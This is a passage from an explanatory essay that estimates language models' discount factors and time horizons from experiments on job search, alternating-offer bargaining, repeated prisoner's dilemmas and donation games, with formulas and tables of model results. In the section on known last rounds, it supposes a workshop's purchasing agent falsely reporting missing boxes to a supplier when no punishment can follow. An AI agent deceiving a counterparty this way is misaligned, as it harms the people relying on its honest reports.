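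A simple rule of thumb, accepting any offer above the average, would produce this combination. If offers are normally distributed with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, the formula gives a model that follows this rule a discount factor of 0.71 when the benefit is 150 and 0.33 when it is 190. Phi 4's results look much like this. Its inferred factor fell by 0.21 when the benefit rose by one standard deviation and rose by 0.19 when the average offer rose by one standard deviation. A real preference about time should not depend on either.

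The stated chance of dying had almost no effect on reservation wages in seven of the eight models. Raising the average offer by one standard deviation raised reservation wages by 24 to 48 dollars, depending on the model, but raising the chance of dying by one standard deviation changed them by less than two dollars in those seven. In OLMo 2, it raised them by more than five dollars, when it should have lowered them because a shorter expected life makes waiting less worthwhile.

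The flat response could come from a model that ignores the sentence about dying or from one that is very impatient. In the example with a benefit of 150, raising the daily chance of dying from 1 to 5 percent should lower a perfectly patient worker's reservation wage from about 278 to 245. For a worker with a discount factor of 0.6, the drop is only about two dollars. The flat response is therefore evidence against a patient model that does the calculation properly.

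### Why job search makes models look impatient

On the 27-question money questionnaire, the small model Qwen3-4B behaved as if a reward lost 20 percent of its value in 100 days, whereas a daily discount factor of 0.8 in the job version means losing 20 percent in one day. The two results come from different models, so part of the gap may be a real difference between the models, but the tasks also differ in ways that would produce a gap.

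A model can answer a money question, which gives one sum and one date, by applying an interest rate. To judge a job offer, it must estimate the value of all the offers that might follow. A model that doesn't do this calculation may simply accept a wage that looks decent. The correct cut-off is also surprisingly high. In the example above, a worker with a discount factor of 0.99 should hold out for at least 278, which is offered about once in 17 days. A cut-off of 229 already seems high, but it implies a discount factor of only 0.9. A model with a long horizon that set its cut-off slightly too low would therefore look much less patient than it was.

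Risk aversion can also look like impatience. Refusing a job is a gamble, and Cook and colleagues' formula assumes a risk-neutral worker, so any risk aversion lowers the estimated discount factor. They tried to separate risk aversion from impatience with control vectors, which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it answers. One set of vectors represented patience and another represented risk tolerance. Both sets changed the answers of some models and not others, with no clear difference between the two sets. A risk vector could move Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Cook and colleagues also assigned the models personas that they expected to convey different levels of patience, but these changed very little.

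Cook and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for settling a user's request quickly, with few follow-up questions. Evidence from shopping agents in a simulated market fits this. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received from a business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions, and second and third proposals often succeeded in 0 to 7 percent of cases. Stopping early is therefore not confined to small open models. But *Magentic Marketplace* did not estimate a discount factor, and even a patient agent has no reason to wait if it does not expect a better proposal.

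### The value of making the first offer

In bargaining, offers come from a partner who also wants a good deal, rather than at random. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one a round later. Both lose from the delay because they discount later rounds.

Let both players have the discount factor d, and let x be the share that a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and will keep x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer must therefore offer dx, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

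x = 1 − dx, so x = 1 / (1 + d)

In theory, the responder accepts the first offer. Solving the formula for the discount factor d gives d = (1 − x)/x, where x is the share that goes to the player who makes the first offer. If that share is 55 percent, d is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the effective horizon is 5.5 rounds.

Patience shrinks the advantage of going first, so this method works poorly for patient players. The first mover gets 52.6 percent with a discount factor of 0.9 (a horizon of ten rounds) and 50.3 percent with a factor of 0.99 (a hundred rounds). A slight preference for round numbers could hide this difference of only 2.4 percentage points.

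When the players have different discount factors, the first mover's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the first mover's discount factor and d₂ is the responder's. A researcher cannot infer both factors from a single share, so they must either assume the factors are equal or know one in advance.

### Early estimates from Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, applied this formula to two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a long-outdated Google model. One copy sold an item that cost it $1,000, and the other valued the item at up to $2,900. Both knew these figures, and the seller made the first offer. The prompts gave no discount factors, but described the agents as patient in one condition and, in the other, as "busy" and wanting to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

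The patient sellers took about 63 percent of the gains and the busy ones about 78 percent. Assuming both sides were equally patient, Deng and colleagues calculated discount factors of about 0.59 and 0.28, which correspond to effective horizons of 2.4 and 1.4 rounds.

The change is in the direction that theory predicts, but the numbers are hard to take literally. The seller's share stayed roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000, which Deng and colleagues treated as evidence for an internal discount factor. Any habit of settling at a fixed fraction of the gains would produce the same result. The agents also haggled for longer than they would have if they were that impatient. In one sample negotiation, two patient agents who did not know each other's limits exchanged ten messages before agreeing. At a discount factor of 0.59 per message, the delay would have destroyed more than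 98 percent of the deal's value.

The seller's advantage also depended on what it knew. When busy sellers did not know the buyer's valuation but buyers still knew the seller's cost, the two sides split the gains about evenly. The formula assumes that both sides are fully informed, so it does not strictly apply here, but it would convert an even split into a discount factor of 1. The same "busy" instruction would then correspond to a factor of 0.28 when the seller knew the buyer's valuation and 1 when it did not.

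Anchoring, in which an opening price pulls the final price towards it, could explain much of the first mover's advantage without any discounting. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports such an effect for GPT and Gemini models trading a camera. Higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and buyers paid less when they made the first offer.

People seem more open to anchoring than models are. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) ran Rubinstein-style bargaining with 13 models and with human participants, using stated discount factors between 0.8 and 1. The correlation between the opener's first offer and its final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. People did better than every model when they opened and worse than every model when they responded. Someone who saw only the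 resulting shares might infer steeper discounting in the human games, although *GLEE* drew their discount factors from the same set as in the other games.

### Bargaining with a stated discount factor

A stated discount factor lets researchers check the method directly, because they know what the answer should be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in negotiations with stated discount factors. The newest models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are older than the strongest models of December 2026. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Both knew each other's discount factors and the formula that reduced their profits after each round. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

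Patience increased a player's share of the gains, but much less than theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's predicted share was about 13 percent, but models playing the buyer got 40.2 percent. With the factors swapped, the predicted share was about 91 percent and the models got 70.9 percent. The swap therefore raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78, and all nine models deviated from the predictions towards an equal split.

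Suppose a researcher knew that the patient side used a discount factor of 0.9 and inferred the other side's factor from these shares. The full-information formula, averaged over which side makes the first offer, gives about 0.85 for the buyers and 0.77 for the sellers, although the prompt had given both a factor of 0.4. The formula is only approximate here because information about demand is private, but that is unlikely to explain errors this large.

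Liang and Xu report that patience was the strongest influence on the buyer's share, accounting for 90 percent of the variation their model explained. But the model explained only about 15 percent of the variation between deals, so patience accounted for roughly 14 percent of the total.

The models also took longer to agree than theory predicts, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. Negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. That reduction was far too small, since a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 loses 60 percent of the remaining value with each extra round. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the prompt and the payoffs, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and efficiency hardly changed. Liang and Xu describe the discount factor as a cue about tempo.

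A firm that delegates its bargaining can therefore give its agent a discount factor that differs from the firm's real one. In Rubinstein's model, a more patient player always gets a larger share, so a firm should never want its agent to seem less patient than the firm is. But Liang and Xu found that when the buyer and seller both had a real factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if the prompt gave them a lower factor. GPT-5-mini's payoff rose by 234 units when the prompt gave it 0.7. As sellers, all nine models earned the most on average when the prompt gave them the real 0.9. If the workshop wrote "be patient" into its agent's prompt, it might get worse terms, depending on the model.

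### When the first mover gets less than half

When both players have the same discount factor, between 0 and 1, the first mover always gets more than half. If the first mover gets less than half, the formula gives a discount factor above 1. A share of 48 percent, for example, gives 0.52/0.48, or 1.08, as if the agent valued next round's payoff more than this round's. The effective horizon has no finite value in this case. Such a result is evidence that something other than discounting determined the split. Rounding the factor down to 1 would wrongly record it as perfect patience.

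In Liang and Xu's main experiment, buyers got 54.1 percent when they opened and 52.8 percent when the seller opened, so sellers who opened got only 47.2 percent. The equal-factor formula, used as a rough guide, gives a discount factor of 0.85 when buyers open and 1.12 when sellers open. Much of the difference comes from the roles. When models bargained with themselves, the buyer's average share was 70 percent for Qwen models, 50 percent for Gemini models and 40 percent for OpenAI models. The order was the same without discounting.

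Averaging over both orders of play removes any fixed advantage for buyers or sellers. The first mover's average share is then 50.65 percent, which implies a discount factor of about 0.97 and a horizon of 39 rounds. That is still far too long, because no model had a stated factor above 0.9, which corresponds to ten rounds. The 0.97 is not a proper estimate, because the four settings mix equal and unequal factors. But with the stated factors, the full-information formula predicts that moving first should raise the buyer's share by about eight percentage points on average, and it raised it by only 1.3.

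Discarding games in which the first mover gets less than half would make players look less patient than they are. Suppose two perfectly patient players split evenly on average, but the first mover gets 45 percent in half the games and 55 percent in the rest. A researcher who keeps only the 55 percent games would infer a discount factor of 0.82 and a horizon of 5.5 rounds, when the true horizon is unlimited.

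Generosity, like patience, can lower the first mover's share. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that some models offered the other player more than half. In a game where the proposer kept everything if the other player refused, Cook and colleagues found that most models still offered close to half, although Gemma 3 offered nothing. A model that was equally generous in Rubinstein's game would look almost perfectly patient, even if its job-search choices implied a discount factor of 0.2. Running a one-round version alongside the full game would help separate generosity from patience, because discounting cannot affect an offer when there is no later round.

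## Cooperation when the chance of another round changes

An agent may cooperate in a repeated game because it values the payoffs from later rounds, or it may do so out of generosity or habit. Researchers can look for a time horizon by varying only the chance of another round. An agent that weighs later rounds should cooperate when the game will probably continue and defect when it will probably stop, while one that cooperates out of habit should play the same way throughout.

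In experiments on models released up to 2025, several models, mainly ones that reason before they answer, cooperated less as another round became less likely, while others cooperated whatever chance the prompt stated. How informative either result is depends on whether the change in probability crosses the threshold below which cooperation stops being worthwhile, and in one of the most detailed experiments it never does.

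### What a patient agent should do

Most of the experiments use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the threshold with a Grim partner is d = 0.5. The table shows the value of cooperating and of defecting for an agent whose own discount factor is 1, so d equals the continuation probability.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Value of cooperating with Grim | Value of defecting against Grim | Trust needed |
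|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 104 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 20% | 15 | 9 | 14% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | never enough |

The last column covers an agent that doesn't know whether its partner plays Grim or always defects. Opening with cooperation against a constant defector loses one point, because the agent gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and can defect from then on. If the partner plays Grim and the stopping probability is 20 percent, cooperating earns 15 − 9 = 6 points more than defecting. If p is the probability that the partner plays Grim, cooperating is worthwhile when 6p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/7.

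A patient agent therefore has little reason to change its opening move as the stopping probability rises from 1 to 25 percent, unless it thinks its partner is very likely to defect. The choice is close at 50 percent, and defection is clearly better at 75 percent. An impatient agent should switch to defection at a lower stopping probability, but only a very impatient one would behave noticeably differently from a patient one. For example, an agent with its own discount factor of 0.7 would still cooperate with Grim at 25 percent (0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525), as would an agent that does not discount at all.

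### Five models at four stopping probabilities

Two agents that both open with cooperation may never defect, so researchers who only watch them play may learn little about how either one handles a defection. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model for its move in five situations: the opening round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. They asked each model every question 50 times. The prompt labelled the moves L and R, did not name the game, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The answers give a complete strategy for an agent that remembers only the previous round, so the researchers could work out how that agent would fare against partners it had never met.

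They then added one line to the prompt, stating the stopping probability. The table shows how many times out of 50 the models cooperated at each probability, in the situations where that count changed noticeably.

| Model | Previous round | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None (opening move) | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 49 | 44 |
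| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both defected | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Model defected, partner cooperated | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Both defected | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | Both defected | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four probabilities. It played a strategy known as Forgiver, always cooperating except in the round after its partner had defected against it. Llama 3.3 played Grim at all four, with two stray exceptions. GPT-4o's answers changed with the probability only after mutual defection, and in no clear direction.

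Gemini and GPT-5 both became less cooperative. Gemini became reluctant to cooperate in the first round. GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round at least 49 times out of 50 at every probability, but it became less willing to restore cooperation after a defection. Nearly all of that change came between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Two copies of GPT-5 playing each other would almost always have cooperated from the start, so an observer of their games would have missed the change.

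Gemini's opening cooperation falls in both sets of figures that Pal and colleagues list, but the size of the fall is uncertain. It drops to 20 percent in the raw counts, which the table uses. In the estimated strategies, Gemini opens with cooperation 98, 74, 50 and 46 percent of the time. The two sets also disagree for GPT-4o.

Claude and Llama's failure to react does not show that they are short-sighted, since a fully patient agent that trusts its partner can cooperate at all four probabilities, though at 0.5 it only breaks even. Gemini's early decline is harder to explain by patience. At 0.2 it defected in the first round of 20 of 50 trials, when a one-in-seven chance of meeting a Grim partner would have justified cooperating. Either Gemini was very suspicious of its partner, it discounted steeply, or it lowered its cooperation roughly in line with the probability without working out the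 payoffs.

Pal and colleagues also ran a one-round version of the game, which helps interpret the results for models whose cooperation did not change with the chance of another round. They removed all mention of later rounds and told the models there would be no further interaction. Llama still cooperated 50 times out of 50, so its opening cooperation in the repeated game is no evidence that it takes future rounds into account. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in the single round, and Gemini did so eight times. Claude's cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether there are later rounds, but not on how many are likely. Either a long time horizon or a simple rule of cooperating in repeated games and defecting in single ones would produce this result.

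Claude's constancy is harder to defend after a defection. Forgiver punishes a defector for one round and then, if both players have just defected, cooperates again. A partner that always defects therefore collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a total of

(5 + d) / (1 − d²)

while steady cooperation gives it 3/(1 − d). With no chance of stopping, both patterns average 3 a round. With any chance of stopping, constant defection comes out ahead because the 5 arrives first. At a stopping probability of 0.01 the defector expects about 301 points instead of 300, which is hardly worth the trouble. At 0.5 it expects 7.3 instead of 6. An agent that was calculating should have forgiven less readily as the game got shorter, and Claude did not.

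Pal and colleagues also checked whether each strategy was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no partner could do better against it than a copy of itself does. The results hardly match the evidence of foresight. Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that adapted in the expected direction, did not produce equilibrium strategies at any of the four probabilities. Llama did at all four, because it played Grim, which is an equilibrium whenever d is at least 0.5. Ranking the models by equilibrium play would therefore put Llama first, even though it was the only model that cooperated every time in a single round.

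For some models, mentioning a stopping probability mattered at least as much as its size. When the original prompt said only that the interaction would last "several rounds", Llama returned to cooperation after mutual defection 28 times out of 50. It almost never did so when the prompt gave a stopping probability, even one of 0.01. GPT-5 became more cooperative instead. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 27 times under the original prompt and 43 times when the prompt gave a probability of 0.01. Comparing "several rounds" with a stated 50 percent chance of stopping would therefore mix the effect of mentioning a probability with the effect of a shorter future.

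Older models could react even more strongly to being told that the game might end. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round once it was told this, however small the chance. None of the five newer models did anything like this.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer, and Pal and colleagues set GPT-5 to high reasoning effort. The settings they list for the other three models include no such step. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect the opportunity to calculate more than attitudes to the future. The 50 repetitions are also less informative than they look, because the researchers chose settings that make answers nearly deterministic. A count of 50 out of 50 shows that the model answers one wording consistently, but it might answer another wording differently.

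### Tournaments that cross the threshold

A stopping probability of 75 percent gives a sharper test. With the same payoffs, the continuation probability of 0.25 is half of what cooperation with a Grim partner requires, so even a fully patient player scores more by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with stopping probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 percent. Each began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies (such as tit for tat and Grim), a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with high scores per move gained copies in the next phase. The prompt stated the payoffs and the stopping probability, told the models to maximise their total score and asked them to reason before choosing.

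| Share of moves that were cooperative | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as a patient, calculating agent should. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99 percent of the time when the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, and 98 percent of the time when that chance was 25 percent. Cooperation was sustainable in both cases. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, it never cooperated again after such a round. The drop in its overall cooperation rate from 85 to 77 percent probably has more to do with its opening moves and the situations it encountered than with a change in how it responded to partners who had cooperated.

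GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate moved in the wrong direction, rising from 87 percent when the stopping probability was 10 percent to 96 percent when it was 75 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play at 75 percent as "pure, unconditional cooperation", which is slightly too strong, since it retaliated in five cases after a partner had defected. The rise also does not show that a shorter future made the model more cooperative. At 75 percent the average match lasts only 1.3 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. At 10 percent only about a tenth are, and many of the rest follow a partner's defection, when GPT-4o mini usually defected too. A model that always opened with cooperation and always retaliated would show the same rise without changing its strategy. The safe conclusion is that GPT-4o mini did not respond to the stopping probability where it should have.

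The same argument strengthens the result for Gemini. Most of its moves at 75 percent came before it had any information about its partner, so the growing number of defectors in the tournament cannot explain its defections. Gemini added to that number itself as it rose from two of the 24 places to 16. Suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection, took the other eight. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

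Neither model resembles people, who opened with cooperation 14 percent of the time in the games Dal Bó and Fréchette classed as unable to support it. The contrast between the two companies' models may not hold up, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in the 75 percent condition. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and GPT-5 responded to the stopping probability in Pal and colleagues' experiment, though only after defections. In the tournaments, the moves alone show that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the stopping probability and GPT-4o mini did not. The models' written rationales are further evidence about how they used it.

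### Donation games with a stated discount factor

An experimenter can also give the agent a discount factor directly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a donation game with nine agents. In each round one agent, the donor, can give up 1 point so that another agent, the recipient, gains 5. Agents alternate between the two roles, but the same two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. The recipient does post a public message about what the donor did, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help.

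If everyone donates only to agents with a clean record, a donor that keeps its record clean pays 1 now, receives 5 in its next round, pays 1 again, and so on. This stream is worth

−1 + 5d − d² + 5d³ − … = (5d − 1) / (1 − d²)

An agent that defects gets nothing from then on, so donating is worthwhile when 5d ≥ 1, or d ≥ 0.2. The general threshold is the cost of a donation divided by its benefit. Zhu and colleagues used discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, which make the stream of payoffs from cooperating worth about −0.5, 2 and 198 points. Agents should therefore switch from defecting to cooperating somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the share of donors that gave, averaged over five runs.

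| Model | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's model in thinking mode switched between giving and not giving where the theory predicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without extended reasoning. At a discount factor of 0.1, where giving loses points, 27 percent of donors gave when extended reasoning was off and none did when it was on. GPT-4o mini gave at every discount factor, just as it had cooperated at every stopping probability in the tournaments. Llama 4 Maverick hardly gave at all at 0.5, as if it needed a much larger future reward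 than the calculation requires.

Results for the other models, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, varied so much between runs that most of the differences between discount factors could be noise. Gemini's standard error, for example, was more than 20 percentage points at each of the three discount factors.

When Zhu and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99 but removed the public messages, o4-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek stopped giving entirely. This was the right response, because future donors could not find out who had given. GPT-4o mini still gave 36 percent of the time. For the models that responded to the discount factor, giving evidently also depended on whether anyone would reward it later, which makes it less likely that they were just matching a high number with a cooperative answer.

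One of DeepSeek's explanations includes such a calculation at 0.5. It gives the value of cooperating as about 2, in line with the formula, and the value of defecting as about −0.333. The second figure is what an agent would get if it defected once and then kept donating with a ruined reputation. An agent that stopped donating would get 0, which is still less than the value of cooperating.

### A stated number and a horizon of one's own

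The donation games show that some models can act on a given discount factor, but not which factor those models would use if none were given. Zhu and colleagues' prompt describes the agent as rational, "self-interested, far-sighted", and gives it the sole objective of maximising its reward at the stated factor. It also suggests a way to check whether defection would be profitable. An agent that follows this prompt cannot apply a preference of its own. The result is therefore closer to Fish and colleagues' competency test, in which the model had to apply a user's stated interest rate, than to their measure of the rate the model chose when none was stated.

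A stopping probability leaves more of the valuation to the agent, because it describes the game rather than telling the agent what to value. The agent still has to supply its own discount factor, and in principle the stopping probability at which it gives up on cooperation reveals that factor. If an agent that trusts its Grim partner switches to defection when the stopping probability reaches 30 percent, its discount factor is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If it switches only at 50 percent, the factor is 1.

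Distrust of the partner can also make an agent switch early, even if the agent does not discount future payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient agent that does the full calculation switches when the chance of another round falls below 50%. An agent that follows a crude rule, defecting whenever the game is more likely than not to end, would switch at the same point. Gemini 2.5 Flash's play in the tournaments is consistent with both the calculation and the rule.

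Varying both the payoffs and the stopping probability would distinguish a patient agent from one following the crude rule. In Fréchette and Yuksel's two games for human subjects, the threshold continuation probabilities were 0.29 and 0.86, so a patient agent with a Grim partner should cooperate at stopping probabilities up to 71 percent in one game but only up to 14 percent in the other. An agent following the crude rule would switch at 50 percent in both. Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs, but in a separate series where the prompt gave no stopping probability, and Payne and Alloui-Cros used one set of payoffs throughout.

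The workshop's purchasing agent would rarely know the chance that its supplier will still be trading next week. It would have to estimate that chance and decide how much to discount later rewards, so small changes in its instructions could matter more than any stated probability. Pal and colleagues' original prompt mentions only "several rounds" and explains that the final reward is the total over all of them. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated in the first round 50, 41 and 50 times out of 50. When the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added, none of the three ever did, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated in the first round every time.

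The switch looks myopic, since steady cooperation with a partner that reciprocates earns more over several rounds. Distrust could explain the models' opening moves, but it explains less well what they did after a round of mutual cooperation. Claude never cooperated again after such a round, while Gemini did so 12 times out of 50 and GPT-4o 15 times. The models may have expected the game to end very soon, given later points little weight, or taken the sentence as a request to beat the other player. Repeating the test with a stated stopping probability of 1 percent would show whether the expected length of the game was the reason.

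## Play with a known, hidden or unstated last round

Suppose the workshop's lease runs out in ten weeks, and both its purchasing agent and the supplier know this. In the tenth week, the agent could falsely report missing boxes without losing any later orders. Experiments with stopping probabilities have no such round, because another can always follow. When researchers announce the last round, they can see whether an agent takes a gain that nobody can punish, and whether it starts defecting earlier because it expects its partner to defect. When they hide the last round or never mention one, the agent has to guess when play will end, which makes its choices much harder to interpret.

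### Reasoning back from the end

Backward induction finds the best move in the last round first and then works towards the start. In a ten-round game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, nothing follows round 10, so defecting there scores more whatever the partner does, just as in a single-round game. In round 9, cooperating could raise the agent's total score only if it made the partner more likely to cooperate in round 10. But a partner that maximises its own score will defect in round 10 anyway, so the agent should defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their donation game, in which nobody ever donates if everybody knows which step is last.

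To conclude that the agent will defect in round 10, we need to assume only that it wants more points. For round 9, we must also assume that it expects its partner to defect in round 10, and each earlier round requires a further assumption about what the players expect each other to expect. The table shows the agent's total score against three partners. All three defect in every round after the agent first defects, but they differ in when they would defect if the agent kept cooperating.

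| Agent's first defection | Partner never defects first | Partner defects in round 10 | Partner defects from round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 28 | 25 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Defecting in round 10 scores only a point or two more than never defecting, whichever partner the agent faces. An agent does best if it first defects one round before its partner would, so with a loyal partner it should wait until the last round. Defecting from round 1, as backward induction prescribes, is a poor choice against all three partners.

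Patience has little to do with defection when the last round is known. A patient agent and a myopic one should both defect in the last round, because there is no later payoff to discount. In every earlier round, an agent with a loyal partner faces the same choice. It can defect now and be punished next round, which is worth 5 + d, or wait one round to defect, which is worth 3 + 5d. Waiting is at least as good when d ≥ 0.5, which is also the Grim threshold. An agent that cooperates nine times and then defects may therefore have an effective horizon of only two rounds. Doubts about a loyal partner can explain why an agent would first defect in round 7, but discounting at a constant rate cannot.

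*SODE* (2026), a study of groups of language model agents, looks for this kind of reasoning by tracking whether the round of first defection moves earlier as the agents play more games, as it does with people. This measure can mislead, because an agent that first defects in round 6 after its partner defected in round 5 may just be retaliating.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues had their five models play ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves, one game per pairing. The prompt included all earlier moves and the current round number. The stated length of the interaction was "10 rounds" in one version of the prompt and "at least 10 rounds" in the other.

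Every model cooperated in every round when the prompt included "at least". Without those words, GPT-5 defected in round 10 of all five of its games and never earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still cooperated to the end. GPT-5 scored 32 against each of these models, and they scored 27 against it. It scored 28 against its own copy.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applied backward induction, but the evidence doesn't establish this for GPT-5. Its play was the best possible reply to the other four models, since all of them cooperated in round 10. Defecting earlier would have helped only against its copy, and the prompt did not identify the partner. GPT-5 may have reasoned back from the last round to the first and doubted that its partner would do the same, or it may only have noticed that round 10 was the last. The models gave single-letter answers,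 so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Doubts about the partner cannot explain why the other four cooperated in round 10, because defecting gives a higher payoff there whatever the partner does. Their cooperation is also odd because a last round has the same payoffs as a single-round game, where Claude and GPT-4o never cooperated and Gemini rarely did. They may have continued the pattern set by nine rounds of mutual cooperation, or treated a cooperative partner as deserving cooperation. The wording could also have contributed, because the single-round prompt ruled out any further interaction with the other agent and the ten-round prompt did not, so a model could have allowed for a later meeting.

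Some newer models do change their play when they know which round is last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models how many rounds they would play. Across the paper's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1, stayed above 54 percent through round 9 and never cooperated in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso gives for people.

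Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, but it may have defected in the other 43 percent without considering that the game was ending. The most capable models in this study played only against scripted opponents, some of which always defect, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, those two rates alone would produce 57 percent cooperation in round 10.

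GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round, which is almost exactly what backward induction predicts. Myopic play predicts the same moves, so a game with a known end cannot distinguish an agent that reasons back from the last round from one that considers only the current round.

A model can also react to the kind of game without keeping track of where it is in the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a common pot paid every player 0.4 tokens, for a net loss of 0.6 to the contributor. The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a continuation probability than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But when told that the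 current round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. Teo suggests that backward induction may need a larger model, though the Claude results suggest that greater ability may not be enough.

### Random and fixed endings of the same length

Comparing random and fixed endings is cleaner when the matches have the same expected length. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with students. In some sessions, a die roll after each round determined whether the match continued, with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so matches lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. The prompt described each model as a UCLA undergraduate who was playing for money and would never face the same partner in more than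 one match.

The payoffs were 65 points each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, and 100 and 10 when only one player defected. The threshold with a Grim partner is therefore 35/65, or about 0.54. Cooperation earns slightly less than defection at a continuation probability of 0.5 and considerably more at 0.75. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Player | 1 round, fixed | 1 round, die | 2 rounds, fixed | 2 rounds on average, die | 4 rounds, fixed | 4 rounds on average, die |
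|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| All six models | 16.2 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 24.0 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
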